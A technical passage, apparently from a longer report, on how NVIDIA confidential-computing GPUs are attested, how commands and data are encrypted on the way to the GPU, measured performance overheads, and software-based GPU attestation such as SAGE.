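3. It sends the first nonce to the GPU and receives the signed report. It verifies the signature with the attestation certificate, and checks the nonce and the firmware identifier.
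4. It reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS from the report. (The VBIOS is the firmware in the GPU's flash memory.)
5. It downloads one manifest of reference values for each version from another NVIDIA service. NVIDIA calls these files reference integrity manifests, or RIMs. Each has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks in the same way, including for revocation.
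6. It merges the two lists of reference values, after making sure that they don't both set a value for the same record, and compares them with the measurements in the report.
7. If everything matches, software in the CVM can put the GPU in its READY state, and the GPU then accepts the customer's programs.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the outcome of each check separately, along with whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are open. In Intel's (2026) example of a Blackwell server, the GPU's certificate is valid until 9999, while the manifests' certificates expire in 2027. A GPU's certificate thus never expires in practice, so NVIDIA has to revoke it if the key leaks. NVIDIA can also revoke a manifest's certificate. According to its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the driver or VBIOS version is then no longer usable and the customer must move to another one.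 This lets NVIDIA retire flawed firmware everywhere without access to the GPUs, as long as verifiers check for revocation.

Customers who don't want to run these checks can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed verdict. To guard against replays in the 2023 design Nertney describes, each server stored nonces for 24 hours and rejected any repeated one for the same GPU. The servers didn't share their lists, so a replay sent to a different server would get through. Customers should therefore check that the nonce in the verdict matches the one they sent.

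In step 7, software in the CVM decides whether to release the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that programs may run only after attestation succeeds, but different software could release the GPU without checking anything. A remote customer who relies on this step needs evidence that the CVM contains a verifier and waits for its result before releasing the GPU.

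### What the 64 records cover

The report can hold 64 measurement records, each with a hash, the hash's size and the type of measurement. The records cover the GPU's fuses, its VBIOS, the firmware that the driver loads, and its configuration. With these records and the certificates, a verifier can identify a remote device and the firmware it runs.

The name "driver manifest" is misleading. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that attestation still succeeded after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's driver. The reply explains that the manifest refers to the GPU firmware that comes with the driver, and that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the driver, which runs on the CPU. This is a serious gap if a customer checks only the GPU's report, because the driver holds the keys that protect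 everything sent to the GPU.

A mismatch can also come from a repair. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses that permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. This changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a healthy, genuine GPU can fail attestation. A verifier that only has hashes can't distinguish such a repair from tampering until NVIDIA adds the new values to its manifests.

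Verifiers must also decide how to treat a measurement that has no reference value. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for combined CPU and GPU results, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). In their sample result, the verifier approves a Blackwell GPU although it found no reference values for the GPU's fuses and one group of firmware. It also approves the CPU's protections while marking them as out of date. The sample only illustrates the format, but a customer who reads only the overall verdict would miss both facts.

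### What vouches for the customer's own programs

None of the 64 records contains a hash of the customer's model or kernels. The GPU produces its report before it accepts any kernels, and the same report would be valid for a language model, a weather simulation or a program that copies prompts into a log.

Evidence about those programs has to come from the CVM that submits them. The CPU's measurement of the CVM covers files on a disk only if something links those files to the measurement. The developer in the forum thread suggests two Linux mechanisms for this, dm-verity and IMA. With dm-verity, the company that runs its language model on a rented server calculates one hash that depends on every block of the disk and includes it in the measured start-up configuration. If an administrator changes a byte of the driver, a kernel or the weights on that disk, the operating system rejects the altered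 block. If the administrator also changes the hash, the CVM's measurement no longer matches the expected value.

With this in place, the company can reason from the CPU's report to the disk, from the disk to the driver and kernels, and from the driver over an encrypted connection to a GPU with known firmware. Kernels that software generates while running have no file hash, so for those the company has to rely on the program that generates them, which is on the measured disk. In either case, the company can answer the third question, which program the machine loaded, only by using measurements on the CPU.

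### Tying the GPU's evidence to the CPU's

Valid CPU and GPU reports are not enough if they come from different machines. For example, an administrator might have two servers. Server A runs the CVM that the customer expects, but its GPU has vulnerable firmware. Server B has a GPU with sound firmware, attached to a virtual machine that the administrator controls. When the customer sends a nonce, the administrator obtains a CPU report from A and a GPU report from B. Both contain the right nonce and pass verification. The customer then releases the model's decryption key to A, where the vulnerable GPU will process the model.

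The customer needs evidence that the GPU in one report is attached to the CVM in the other, and the CVM's measurement can provide it. If the measured software includes an honest driver and verifier, the driver establishes keys with whichever GPU is attached and fetches the report from that GPU. On server A, this software would receive the vulnerable GPU's report and stop. The GPU's evidence is as trustworthy as the software that collected it, and the CPU's report identifies that software.

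Attesting only the GPU is therefore of limited use for confidential computing. Intel states that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. Intel Trust Authority, the company's attestation service, accepts CPU and GPU evidence in one request. It checks the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS and includes NVIDIA's result in its own.

Kostal and colleagues include an entry in the result for whether the components belong together, which can be true, false or unknown. They intend customers to release secrets only if this entry is true and the verifier trusts every component. The result also includes a temporary public key for encrypting those secrets. Another entry gives the purpose of the GPU's evidence, because a GPU can also produce reports for the operator's own monitoring. A customer shouldn't accept those reports as proof that confidential mode protects their data.

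Even a combined result describes the machine only as it was when it collected the evidence. NVIDIA treats attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. The draft format assumes that the set of devices stays fixed afterwards. If an operator could plug in another GPU while the CVM was running, the old result would not cover it, so the system must block such changes or repeat the whole attestation.

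### Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell GPUs have the same kind of fused key, and according to the Linux documentation they boot like Hopper GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a CVM on a Hopper server can have eight GPUs, but that these exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but every GPU still needs its own report. Intel's service can process eight reports in a single request. The draft by Kostal and colleagues still assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out models too large for one GPU.

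The second change is that Blackwell supports TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), a standard that lets an approved device read a CVM's private memory directly. Under TDISP, a trusted component on the CPU's side verifies the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision on whether to trust the GPU. The processor, its firmware and the operating system must all support TDISP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used the older method for both generations, and that Linux received its first support for TDISP in February 2026.

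Vera Rubin, the next generation, extends protection from one server to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, its NVL72 system combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs and encrypts every connection between them. A customer must establish that more than a hundred chips are genuine, run approved firmware and belong to the same system. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, calls it a challenge to attest all these devices as one trusted system, and lists a talk on NVIDIA's approach. A single substituted GPU or network switch could expose data from the others, so the all-or-nothing rule becomes more important as the number of parts increases. A failed check on one chip can also hold up the entire rack.

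### What depends on NVIDIA alone

NVIDIA makes the GPU, installs its identity key, signs its certificates and firmware, and publishes the reference values. It also runs the service that reports revoked certificates. If NVIDIA released malicious firmware with a matching manifest, all the checks described above would succeed. An intruder who obtained the company's signing keys, or a government that forced it to cooperate, could do the same. The CPU's evidence doesn't help, because Intel and AMD don't independently know what the GPU's firmware should be.

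Running the verifier locally removes only some of this dependence. Intel's service can check GPU evidence without calling NRAS, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status. The main benefit is availability, because in the standard arrangement Intel issues no result if NRAS is down. An isolated site can store the manifests and revocation lists in advance, but it may then accept a GPU or driver that NVIDIA has since revoked. Local verification also gives NVIDIA less information, because NVIDIA collects NRAS users' IP addresses and unique GPU identities.

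NVIDIA has published the source code of its operating-system drivers and of a verifier, so outsiders can inspect the software that requests and checks the attestation evidence. Most of the firmware inside the GPU is closed source. On an H100, a matching hash shows that the GPU runs the firmware version NVIDIA approved, but nobody outside the company can confirm what source code it was built from. With Caliptra, anyone can compile the published firmware and compare its hash with the one a chip reports.

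## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: how commands and data are protected, and what it costs

After a GPU passes attestation, the customer's programs and data still have to reach it through memory and wiring that the cloud operator controls. Researchers proposed ways to protect this route before NVIDIA sold a confidential GPU. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) changed the GPU's command processor, which reads commands from the queue and starts the work, so that the GPU itself would keep one customer's memory separate from everyone else's. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang and colleagues, 2019) presented HIX, which changed the hardware that connects the GPU to the CPU without modifying the GPU.

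Graviton and HIX both required hardware changes that only a chipmaker could make. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that Graviton's inventors could test it only in emulation, because NVIDIA's chips are proprietary, and that HIX offered no defence against physical attacks on the PCIe link or the GPU's memory. NVIDIA could change its own chips and firmware, and its design, like Graviton, puts much of the protection inside the GPU.

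### Agreeing on keys

The CVM and the GPU need encryption keys that the hypervisor doesn't have. When NVIDIA's driver starts inside the CVM, it opens an SPDM session with the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the two sides then perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends a public value, keeps a private one, and calculates the same master secret from its own private value and the other side's public value. The hypervisor carries the messages but can't calculate the secret from them. It could still try to impersonate the GPU, so SPDM also authenticates the device.

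On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the master secret:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies (2), memory transfers in each direction (2), two kinds of memory-fault report (2) | 6 |
| SEC2, the secure processor | Encryption and signing of messages from applications, from the driver and for erasing memory (2 × 3) | 6 |
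| Eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory | Each direction, separately for applications and for the driver (8 × 2 × 2) | 32 |

Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. For example, an attacker who obtained an application's key could not use it to forge the driver's management commands.

### From the CVM to protected GPU memory

Suppose the company with the rented server wants its GPU to multiply two matrices. The kernel and its data travel as follows:

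1. Inside the CVM's private memory, the driver encrypts the kernel's machine code and the model's weights with AES-GCM. This method also produces an authentication tag, a short value that nobody can calculate without the key.
2. The driver copies the encrypted data and the tag to a staging buffer, the shared memory that both the GPU and the hypervisor can access. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches the contents over PCIe and recalculates the tag. If the tags match, it decrypts the data into the protected region of GPU memory. If they differ, the transfer fails.
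4. The driver sends an encrypted launch command with the number of threads and the addresses of the kernel and its inputs.
5. The GPU's cores run the kernel. The GPU blocks any attempt by these cores to access memory outside the protected region.
6. A copy engine encrypts the result with the key for the opposite direction and places it in a staging buffer. The driver checks the tag and decrypts the result inside the CVM.

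The kernel and the weights normally stay in GPU memory, so the driver doesn't have to send them again for every word of an answer.

Some of this sequence is inference. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identifies which keys NVIDIA's closed CUDA software requests, but not exactly how the software uses them for kernels and launch commands. NVIDIA confirmed in 2023 that the system encrypts and signs all command buffers and kernels before they cross PCIe.

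The H100 doesn't encrypt the data in its own memory. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it is in the same package as the processor. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has external memory chips, and NVIDIA (2025) says in its release notes that this GPU encrypts the traffic to them.

### How counters defeat replay

AES-GCM needs a key, a message and an initialization vector (IV), which must never repeat under the same key. Each channel between the CVM and the GPU has one IV counter per direction. Both ends increase the counter after every message, and the receiver always uses its own count, whatever the message contains.

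For example, the hypervisor might copy a launch command that the driver sent as message 41 and put it back in the staging buffer when message 57 is due. The GPU calculates the tag with IV 57, finds that it doesn't match the one attached to the message, and rejects the message. It would also detect a skipped or swapped message. The hypervisor can still halt the work by destroying messages.

NVIDIA warns in its release notes that in Hopper's eight-GPU mode an application will crash when it runs out of IVs. The IV has 96 bits, enough for about 8 × 10^28 values, and a channel sending a million messages per second would take more than a quadrillion years to use them all. The counter therefore probably occupies only part of the 96 bits. Another part presumably distinguishes the channels, since channels on the same copy engine share keys.

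Replacing the keys solves the problem, but in August 2025 neither Hopper's eight-GPU mode nor the Blackwell GPUs supported replacing them while a CVM was running, so customers had to restart the CVM to get new keys.

### What the channel proves, and to whom

The third question is which program the machine loaded, and the encrypted channel extends the answer to the GPU. The CPU's report identifies the software in the CVM, and the channel ensures that the GPU receives the kernels and commands this software sent, unaltered and in order.

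Only the two ends of the channel get this assurance. Unlike a digital signature, an authentication tag is made with a key that both sides have, so either could have produced it. If the company showed an auditor a recording of the tagged commands, the auditor couldn't tell whether the GPU had ever received them. The keys also disappear when the GPU resets.

An accelerator could instead add each command to a running hash, as in the extend rule, and sign the final value. A third party could then compare that value with the hash of the commands the CPU was expected to send. GuardNN, a research design for an accelerator, takes a similar approach. NVIDIA's GPUs produce no such record. Software in the CVM could log the commands and sign the log, but an auditor would have to trust that software to log them accurately. Even a perfect record of the commands would not show which machine instructions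 the GPU's cores executed inside each kernel.

### Six data paths and their gaps

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also checks whether all traffic between the CVM and an H100 is fully protected. It examines the shared memory from the hypervisor's side, using driver versions 550 and 570, and identifies six data paths.

| Data path | What it carries | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands | The driver's requests to the GSP and the replies | Encrypted contents, but mostly plaintext metadata |
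| GSP memory transfers | Data that the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory | Encrypted contents, but timing that reveals transfer size |
| Memory faults | Reports of errors, such as access to an invalid address | Encrypted reports, but the host can see when a new one arrives |
| Unified virtual memory | Data that moves automatically between CPU and GPU memory | Encrypted contents, but unprotected queue data in SEC2's channel |
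| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe memory that a program has freed | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA | The customer's kernels, data and launch commands | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these findings exposes a customer's weights or prompts. The plaintext metadata lets an attacker follow the progress of management commands. The researchers argue that an attacker who changed it might also be able to repeat, skip or reorder those commands, but they don't report carrying out such an attack. If the GSP counts its messages as the copy engines do, a reordered command would fail its check.

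Timing also leaks limited information about transfer size. Across 4,394 transfers, those between 8 and 256 bytes took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer can therefore tell large transfers from small ones but learns little about their exact size.

The unprotected completion signals are more worrying, because they affect integrity. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so the host can alter the signals SEC2 sends the driver when it finishes erasing memory. The researchers found no explanation for this limitation and asked NVIDIA to clarify it.

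The CUDA path is the largest uncertainty because it carries nearly everything the customer wants to keep secret. Its software is closed, so the researchers could only describe what it should protect.

The researchers blame the gaps on driver code that predates confidential computing and that NVIDIA has to update one path at a time. They recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the metadata as well as the contents, protect the erasure channel better, and hide timing differences by making operations take constant time or adding random noise. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper records no response. Newer drivers have two dedicated keys for memory erasure, but one is still unused. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the erasure commands.

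### Replacing the staging buffers

TDISP, the standard for giving an approved device direct access to a CVM's private memory, removes the need for the staging buffers. The hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic using a companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), and marks the packets that belong to trusted transfers. A unit on the CPU's side then checks that the device is allowed to access the requested memory.

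This means the driver no longer has to encrypt data in software or decide which data to protect. It should also close many of the metadata gaps, because command queues could move into private memory. But the CVM must trust the GPU with that memory, and on Intel processors the GPU becomes part of the CVM's TCB.

Intel calls its version of this technology TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must also let the encrypted packets through. In August 2025, all of NVIDIA's supported confidential modes still used staging buffers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, dated June 2026, reports that driver version 595 still used them on an Intel server and that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for that platform. Customers in late 2026 should therefore assume that their data passes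 through staging buffers unless their provider can show otherwise.

Encrypted NVLink arrived sooner. Without link encryption, two GPUs would also need a staging buffer. The sending GPU would encrypt data into a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would copy and decrypt it. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink, but in August 2025 NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. A user later confirmed in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that systems with eight B200 GPUs worked with driver 590. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs on the B200 and the newer B300.

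Connections between servers are still slow because NVIDIA's confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they normally can. Data must instead go from the first GPU through both servers' CPUs to the second GPU, which hampers models that run across several servers.

### Where the overhead arises

The June 2026 benchmark, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, used a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. For each comparison, they ran the same workload on the same disks and GPUs with confidential computing on and off. The table shows tokens per second for inference and seconds per step for training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

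| Workload | GPUs | Ordinary | Confidential | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang, 64 requests at once | 1 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% less throughput |
| Qwen3.5-9B, standard vLLM, 8 requests | 1 | 1,772 | 1,179 | 33% less |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, SGLang, 64 requests | 1 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% less |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 32 requests | 8 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% less |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 32 requests | 4 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% less |
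| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% longer |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% longer |

The table shows that the slowdown depends heavily on the serving framework, the program that schedules users' requests on the GPU (here SGLang or vLLM). The delays come from communication. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, because the cores work on unencrypted data.

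Launching kernels is one source of delay. Submitting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode raised the step time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the program combined the launches into a CUDA graph, a recorded series that it can start with one command, the step time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

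Asad and Grunseid estimate the extra time per step in confidential mode by multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds. The estimate works well for Qwen3.5-9B, where about 185 launches explain the extra 2.28 milliseconds per step. It is too low for the synthetic test, where 181 launches would account for only about 2.2 of the extra 3.7 milliseconds. With eight GPUs in confidential mode, they measured about 31 microseconds per launch, so they advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

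Reading each new token back to the CPU adds a further delay. SGLang normally does this while the GPU computes the next token, but in confidential mode the copy goes through a staging buffer and the GPU has to wait for it. For Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, the average wait for the first token grew from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the interval between later tokens grew from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds.

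Patches that move the copying to a separate thread remove most of this slowdown. A patched server running Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU lost less than 1% of its throughput with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Fixed delays matter less to this model because it is nine times as large as Qwen3-8B. But in another single-GPU test, the patches cut the interval between tokens from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched ordinary mode, so they seem to account for most of the improvement.

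With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink adds overhead that software cannot remove. Copy engines moved data between GPUs about 11% more slowly. Throughput in all-reduce, an operation that combines partial results from every GPU, fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. The benchmark's table lists this as a 10% loss, but the drop works out to 16%. The delay for a small write to another GPU roughly quadrupled, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

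The slowdown depends on how often a model's GPUs communicate. MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters, and its GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers but about 1% for 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the encrypted traffic, and the server kept about 94% of its throughput. Training slows more because the GPUs exchange results throughout.

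### NVIDIA's figures and other measurements

NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing runs at 98% of ordinary performance. In its own results for Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, averaging 3.9%, and only two of the fourteen settings reached 98%. NVIDIA used the patched software for these results. Its table omits the time to first token, although the accompanying text says it is included.

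Several other groups found larger losses:

- *EnclaveX* measured the small model Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, a Hopper GPU. The throughput overhead was 62.8% with one request at a time and fell to 35.0% with 64.
- Yin and Wang (2026) found that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its ordinary speed, but that serving language models on two Blackwell platforms still lost 13–27% of throughput. They blame the connection between the CVM and the GPU.
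- Tinfoil (2026) reports that on Blackwell the delay between tokens grew by about 1% with a serving framework adapted to confidential computing, by about 30% with an unadapted one under heavy computation, and by over 100% with few simultaneous requests. Training slowed by 18–32%.

These results are compatible with NVIDIA's because they cover different conditions. Losing a few per cent of throughput is realistic for a large model serving many users on patched software. Small models, unpatched frameworks and servers with few simultaneous requests can lose a third or more, because the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step.

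Loading a model is also slower in confidential mode. The benchmark transferred data from the CPU to a B200 at 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode, but at 3.5 GB/s in one confidential-mode test and about 10 GB/s in another, partly because only one CPU core at a time encrypts the data for each GPU. At these rates, loading 100 GB of weights would take between 10 and 29 seconds instead of about two. This hardly matters for a server that keeps the same model in memory for weeks, but it could be a serious drawback for one that switches models on demand.

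## SAGE: checking GPU code without hardware support

NVIDIA's A100, the data centre GPU that preceded the H100, has no confidential mode and can't give a customer a signed report on itself. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) tries to fill this gap with software. It sends the GPU a puzzle that, if the design works, only one known piece of code can solve in time. SAGE addresses the third question, which program the machine loaded, and assumes that the device and its firmware can be trusted.

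The idea of checking code without hardware support is older than GPU computing. SWATT applied it to small embedded devices in 2004, and Pioneer applied it to Intel's Pentium 4 processor in 2005. Adrian Perrig, one of SAGE's designers, helped create both.

### How the check runs

The verifier is a program in an SGX enclave on the same machine as the GPU. The check runs as follows:

1. The customer attests the enclave remotely.
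2. The enclave copies a verification function into a 524,288-byte buffer in GPU memory. The function occupies the start of the buffer, and pseudo-random data fills the rest.
3. The enclave sends an unpredictable challenge and starts a timer. Each of the GPU's threads derives its starting values from the challenge.
4. Each thread repeatedly reads a piece of the buffer and mixes it into a running checksum, which determines the next address to read. The GPU then combines the threads' checksums into one.
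5. The enclave stops the timer when the answer arrives. It calculates the same checksum on the CPU, and accepts the GPU's answer only if it was both correct and on time.
6. The enclave and the verification function agree on an encryption key.
7. The verification function measures the customer's kernel. In the preprint by Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), also titled *SAGE*, the measurement is h = H(r || code), where r is a nonce from the enclave. If h is correct, the function launches the kernel itself, so no other program can take over the GPU between the check and the launch.

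Ivanov and colleagues call the verified function a dynamic root of trust, because the enclave establishes trust in it while the machine is running.

Step 6 uses the checksum c as a short-lived secret because the GPU has no certified key to prove its identity. The GPU picks a random number s, calculates w = H(c || s) and sends H(H(w)) with its timed answer, authenticated with c. It later uses w to authenticate its public value for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and reveals s only at the end. An attacker who intercepts the challenge can also calculate c, but doing so took at least 21.6 seconds on the CPUs tested, compared with half a second on the GPU. By then the enclave has accepted the GPU's H(H(w)), and the attacker can't calculate w without s.

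The designers verified this key exchange with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. The proof assumes that c stays secret long enough, so it depends on the timing.

### Why a forged answer takes longer

An attacker might alter the verification function so that it leaks the encryption key. The altered bytes would change the checksum, so the attacker keeps a copy of the original bytes and redirects any read of the altered ones to that copy. But the addresses depend unpredictably on the challenge, so the altered function has to check every address before reading it, which adds work to every round.

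The attacker could also leave the original function in place, calculate the checksum over it and run an altered version elsewhere in memory. To counter this, the function rewrites one of its own instructions in each round, using the current checksum. The attacker would have to track the change in both copies, which again takes time.

The GPU must have no spare capacity for this extra work. SAGE therefore occupies all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors and all their registers, the fastest storage on the chip. A read from GPU memory can take 250 to 500 clock cycles, so the threads do further arithmetic on the checksum while they wait.

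The check works if a time limit can separate honest runs from forged ones:

slowest honest run < time limit < fastest forged run

Suppose the function runs N rounds of t seconds each, a forgery adds e seconds to each round, and the total time normally varies by up to v seconds in either direction. The condition is then

N × t + v < time limit < N × (t + e) − v

A time limit can separate honest runs from forged ones only if N × e is greater than 2v. In an example with invented numbers, an honest round takes 5 microseconds (t), forgery adds 0.05 microseconds to each round (e), and the total time varies by up to 1 millisecond either way (v). With 100,000 rounds, honest runs take 499 to 501 milliseconds and forged runs take 504 to 506, so a limit of 502 separates them. With 10,000 rounds and the same variation, honest runs take 49 to 51 milliseconds and forged runs take 49.5 to 51.5, so no limit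 can separate them.

### Results on the A100

Ivanov and colleagues tested four versions of the checksum function. The last column gives the time an Intel server CPU needed to calculate the expected answer.

| Version | Rounds | Average GPU time | Share of peak speed | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 100,000 | 0.4941 s | 99% | 102 s |
| Same, with one added instruction that does nothing | 100,000 | 0.4977 s | 98% | 102 s |
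| Self-modifying code | 1,000 | 0.1309 s | 75% | 47 s |
| Self-modifying code and an inner loop | 1,000 | 12.40 s | 100% | 2,337 s |

SAGE sets the time limit at 0.4964 seconds, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average for honest runs. About 0.5% of honest runs exceed the limit, and the enclave then repeats the check. The fastest run with one added idle instruction took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. This is a demanding test because a real forgery would need more than one such instruction.

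The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that nobody can add an instruction without detection. The average tampered run was about 1.4 standard deviations above the limit. If tampered runs followed the bell curve that the paper assumes for honest ones, about 7% would pass. None passed in 100 runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and every repeated check gives the attacker another chance. More rounds would widen the gap between the average tampered run and the limit.

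A more serious problem is that the designers measured this margin without self-modifying code, their defence against the decoy attack. The A100 has no instruction for clearing its instruction cache, so a program that rewrites itself has to be larger than the cache for the change to take effect. The GPU then spends much of its time waiting for instructions and reaches only 75% of its peak speed, and an attacker could use the idle time for extra work. The inner loop fills that time, but the CPU then needs 39 minutes to calculate the answer, which the designers consider impractical. None of the four versions therefore combines the full defence, a tested margin and a practical checking time. The designers believe NVIDIA could solve the problem with a small hardware change.

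Once the check is over, SAGE adds less than 5% to the running time of kernels that take longer than 14.24 milliseconds. Many language model kernels finish in tens of microseconds, so their relative overhead could be much higher. Copying data into protected memory takes about 2.2 milliseconds more per gigabyte. These figures exclude encryption, which the designers left to the user.

### What the timing argument assumes

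According to *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, software-based attestation usually assumes that attackers can't get help from other devices and that nobody can speed up the checksum code by optimising or parallelising it. SAGE also depends on exact knowledge of the GPU and on a sound enclave.

**The checksum code is close to the fastest possible.** It runs at 99% of the GPU's peak speed, so the chip can hardly run these instructions faster, but a shorter series of instructions might give the same answer. The designers expect such shortcuts to exist for some long or badly chosen sequences, and they interrupt the arithmetic with random memory reads to keep shortcuts from saving time. They had to work out the A100's instruction format themselves because NVIDIA publishes little about it, and they assume that attackers don't know of any undocumented features.

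Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, call SWATT and Pioneer largely heuristic, because neither has a proven minimum for the work a forger must do. They build on a 2019 result by Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo, who replaced the improvised checksum with a polynomial,

H(v) = Σ (v_i ⊕ s_i) × x^i mod p

where v_i are the words of memory, s_i are coefficients made from k random values, x is a random number, p is a prime and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. In a detailed model of a processor, any program that gives the right answer needs at least (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles, where d is the highest power of x, except with a probability of at most 3/p. For k = 10 and d = 100,000, this is 33.6 million cycles. Doku and Dinda implemented the method on a small ARM board, where it checked 192 KB of memory in about 10 seconds and could detect a single malicious instruction. Ivanov and colleagues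 suggest adapting the proof to GPUs as future work. A GPU version would need a model of thousands of threads running at once, on hardware whose details are secret.

**The verifier must know the exact hardware**, because the time limit applies to one GPU model at one clock speed. In SAGE's test, the added instruction slowed the function by 0.7%, so a GPU running 1% faster than the verifier believed would hide it. The published design therefore assumes that the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware, and that the attacker can change only software. This suits a company worried about intruders on its own servers, but not one that suspects its cloud provider of swapping the GPU.

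The preprint's threat model included an attacker with physical access but treated NVIDIA's driver as trusted. In the published version, the attacker controls the operating system, and SAGE protects the customer's code and data by keeping them in a type of GPU memory that NVIDIA's programming interface can't access from the CPU. That guarantee covers only NVIDIA's own software, and an attacker who controls the operating system could load a different driver. The paper doesn't show that the memory would remain protected in that case.

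**No faster device answers in place of the GPU.** An attacker could forward the challenge to a faster GPU. To prevent this within one machine, SAGE checks the fastest GPU first and keeps control of it while checking the others. For GPUs elsewhere, SAGE relies on network delay and proposes choosing the number of rounds so that the delay exceeds the detection margin.

This conflicts with the need for many rounds. Suppose an attacker has a GPU twice as fast in the same data centre, with a network round trip of 0.1 milliseconds. That GPU would finish a half-second check about a quarter of a second early, leaving ample time to relay the answer. To prevent this, the honest run would have to take less than 0.2 milliseconds, but SAGE's honest runs had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Shorter runs might vary less, but the paper doesn't test whether a forgery would still be detectable. The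 problem has grown since 2023 because GPUs much faster than the A100 are now easy to rent.

SAGE assumes that the SGX enclave is secure, since a remote customer's only evidence that the GPU passed is the enclave's report. Its threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks on SGX. An attacker who extracted the enclave's keys through such an attack could report a successful check that never took place. SAGE therefore still needs an attestation key in the CPU, though not in the GPU.

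The enclave also needs a trustworthy clock. According to *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026), timing checks require a time source that the attacker can't control, and it must be outside the machine if the attacker controls the operating-system kernel. SAGE's attacker controls the kernel, but Ivanov and colleagues don't explain how the enclave obtains a trustworthy time. Even with a good clock, the operating system could pause the enclave after it released the challenge but before it started the timer, which would give a forger extra time that the timer didn't count.

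SAGE's check ends when the customer's kernel starts. An attacker may be able to use any part of the GPU that the kernel leaves idle, so SAGE requires kernels that fill the whole chip. An unaltered kernel can also take an unintended path while it runs, a problem that *WarpGuard* (2026) addresses.

### Honeycomb: analysing programs before they load

SAGE verifies that a kernel is the one the customer sent, but doesn't examine what it can do. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead analyses each kernel's machine code before loading it on an AMD gaming GPU. Its validator works out which addresses each memory instruction could reach. For example, a kernel with 128 groups of 256 threads, each writing four bytes side by side, touches 131,072 bytes. If the permitted region has that much room after the starting address, no thread can write outside it. Where the validator can't determine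 the range, the developer has to add a check that runs with the kernel. The validator rejects self-modifying code, so it would reject SAGE's full checksum function.

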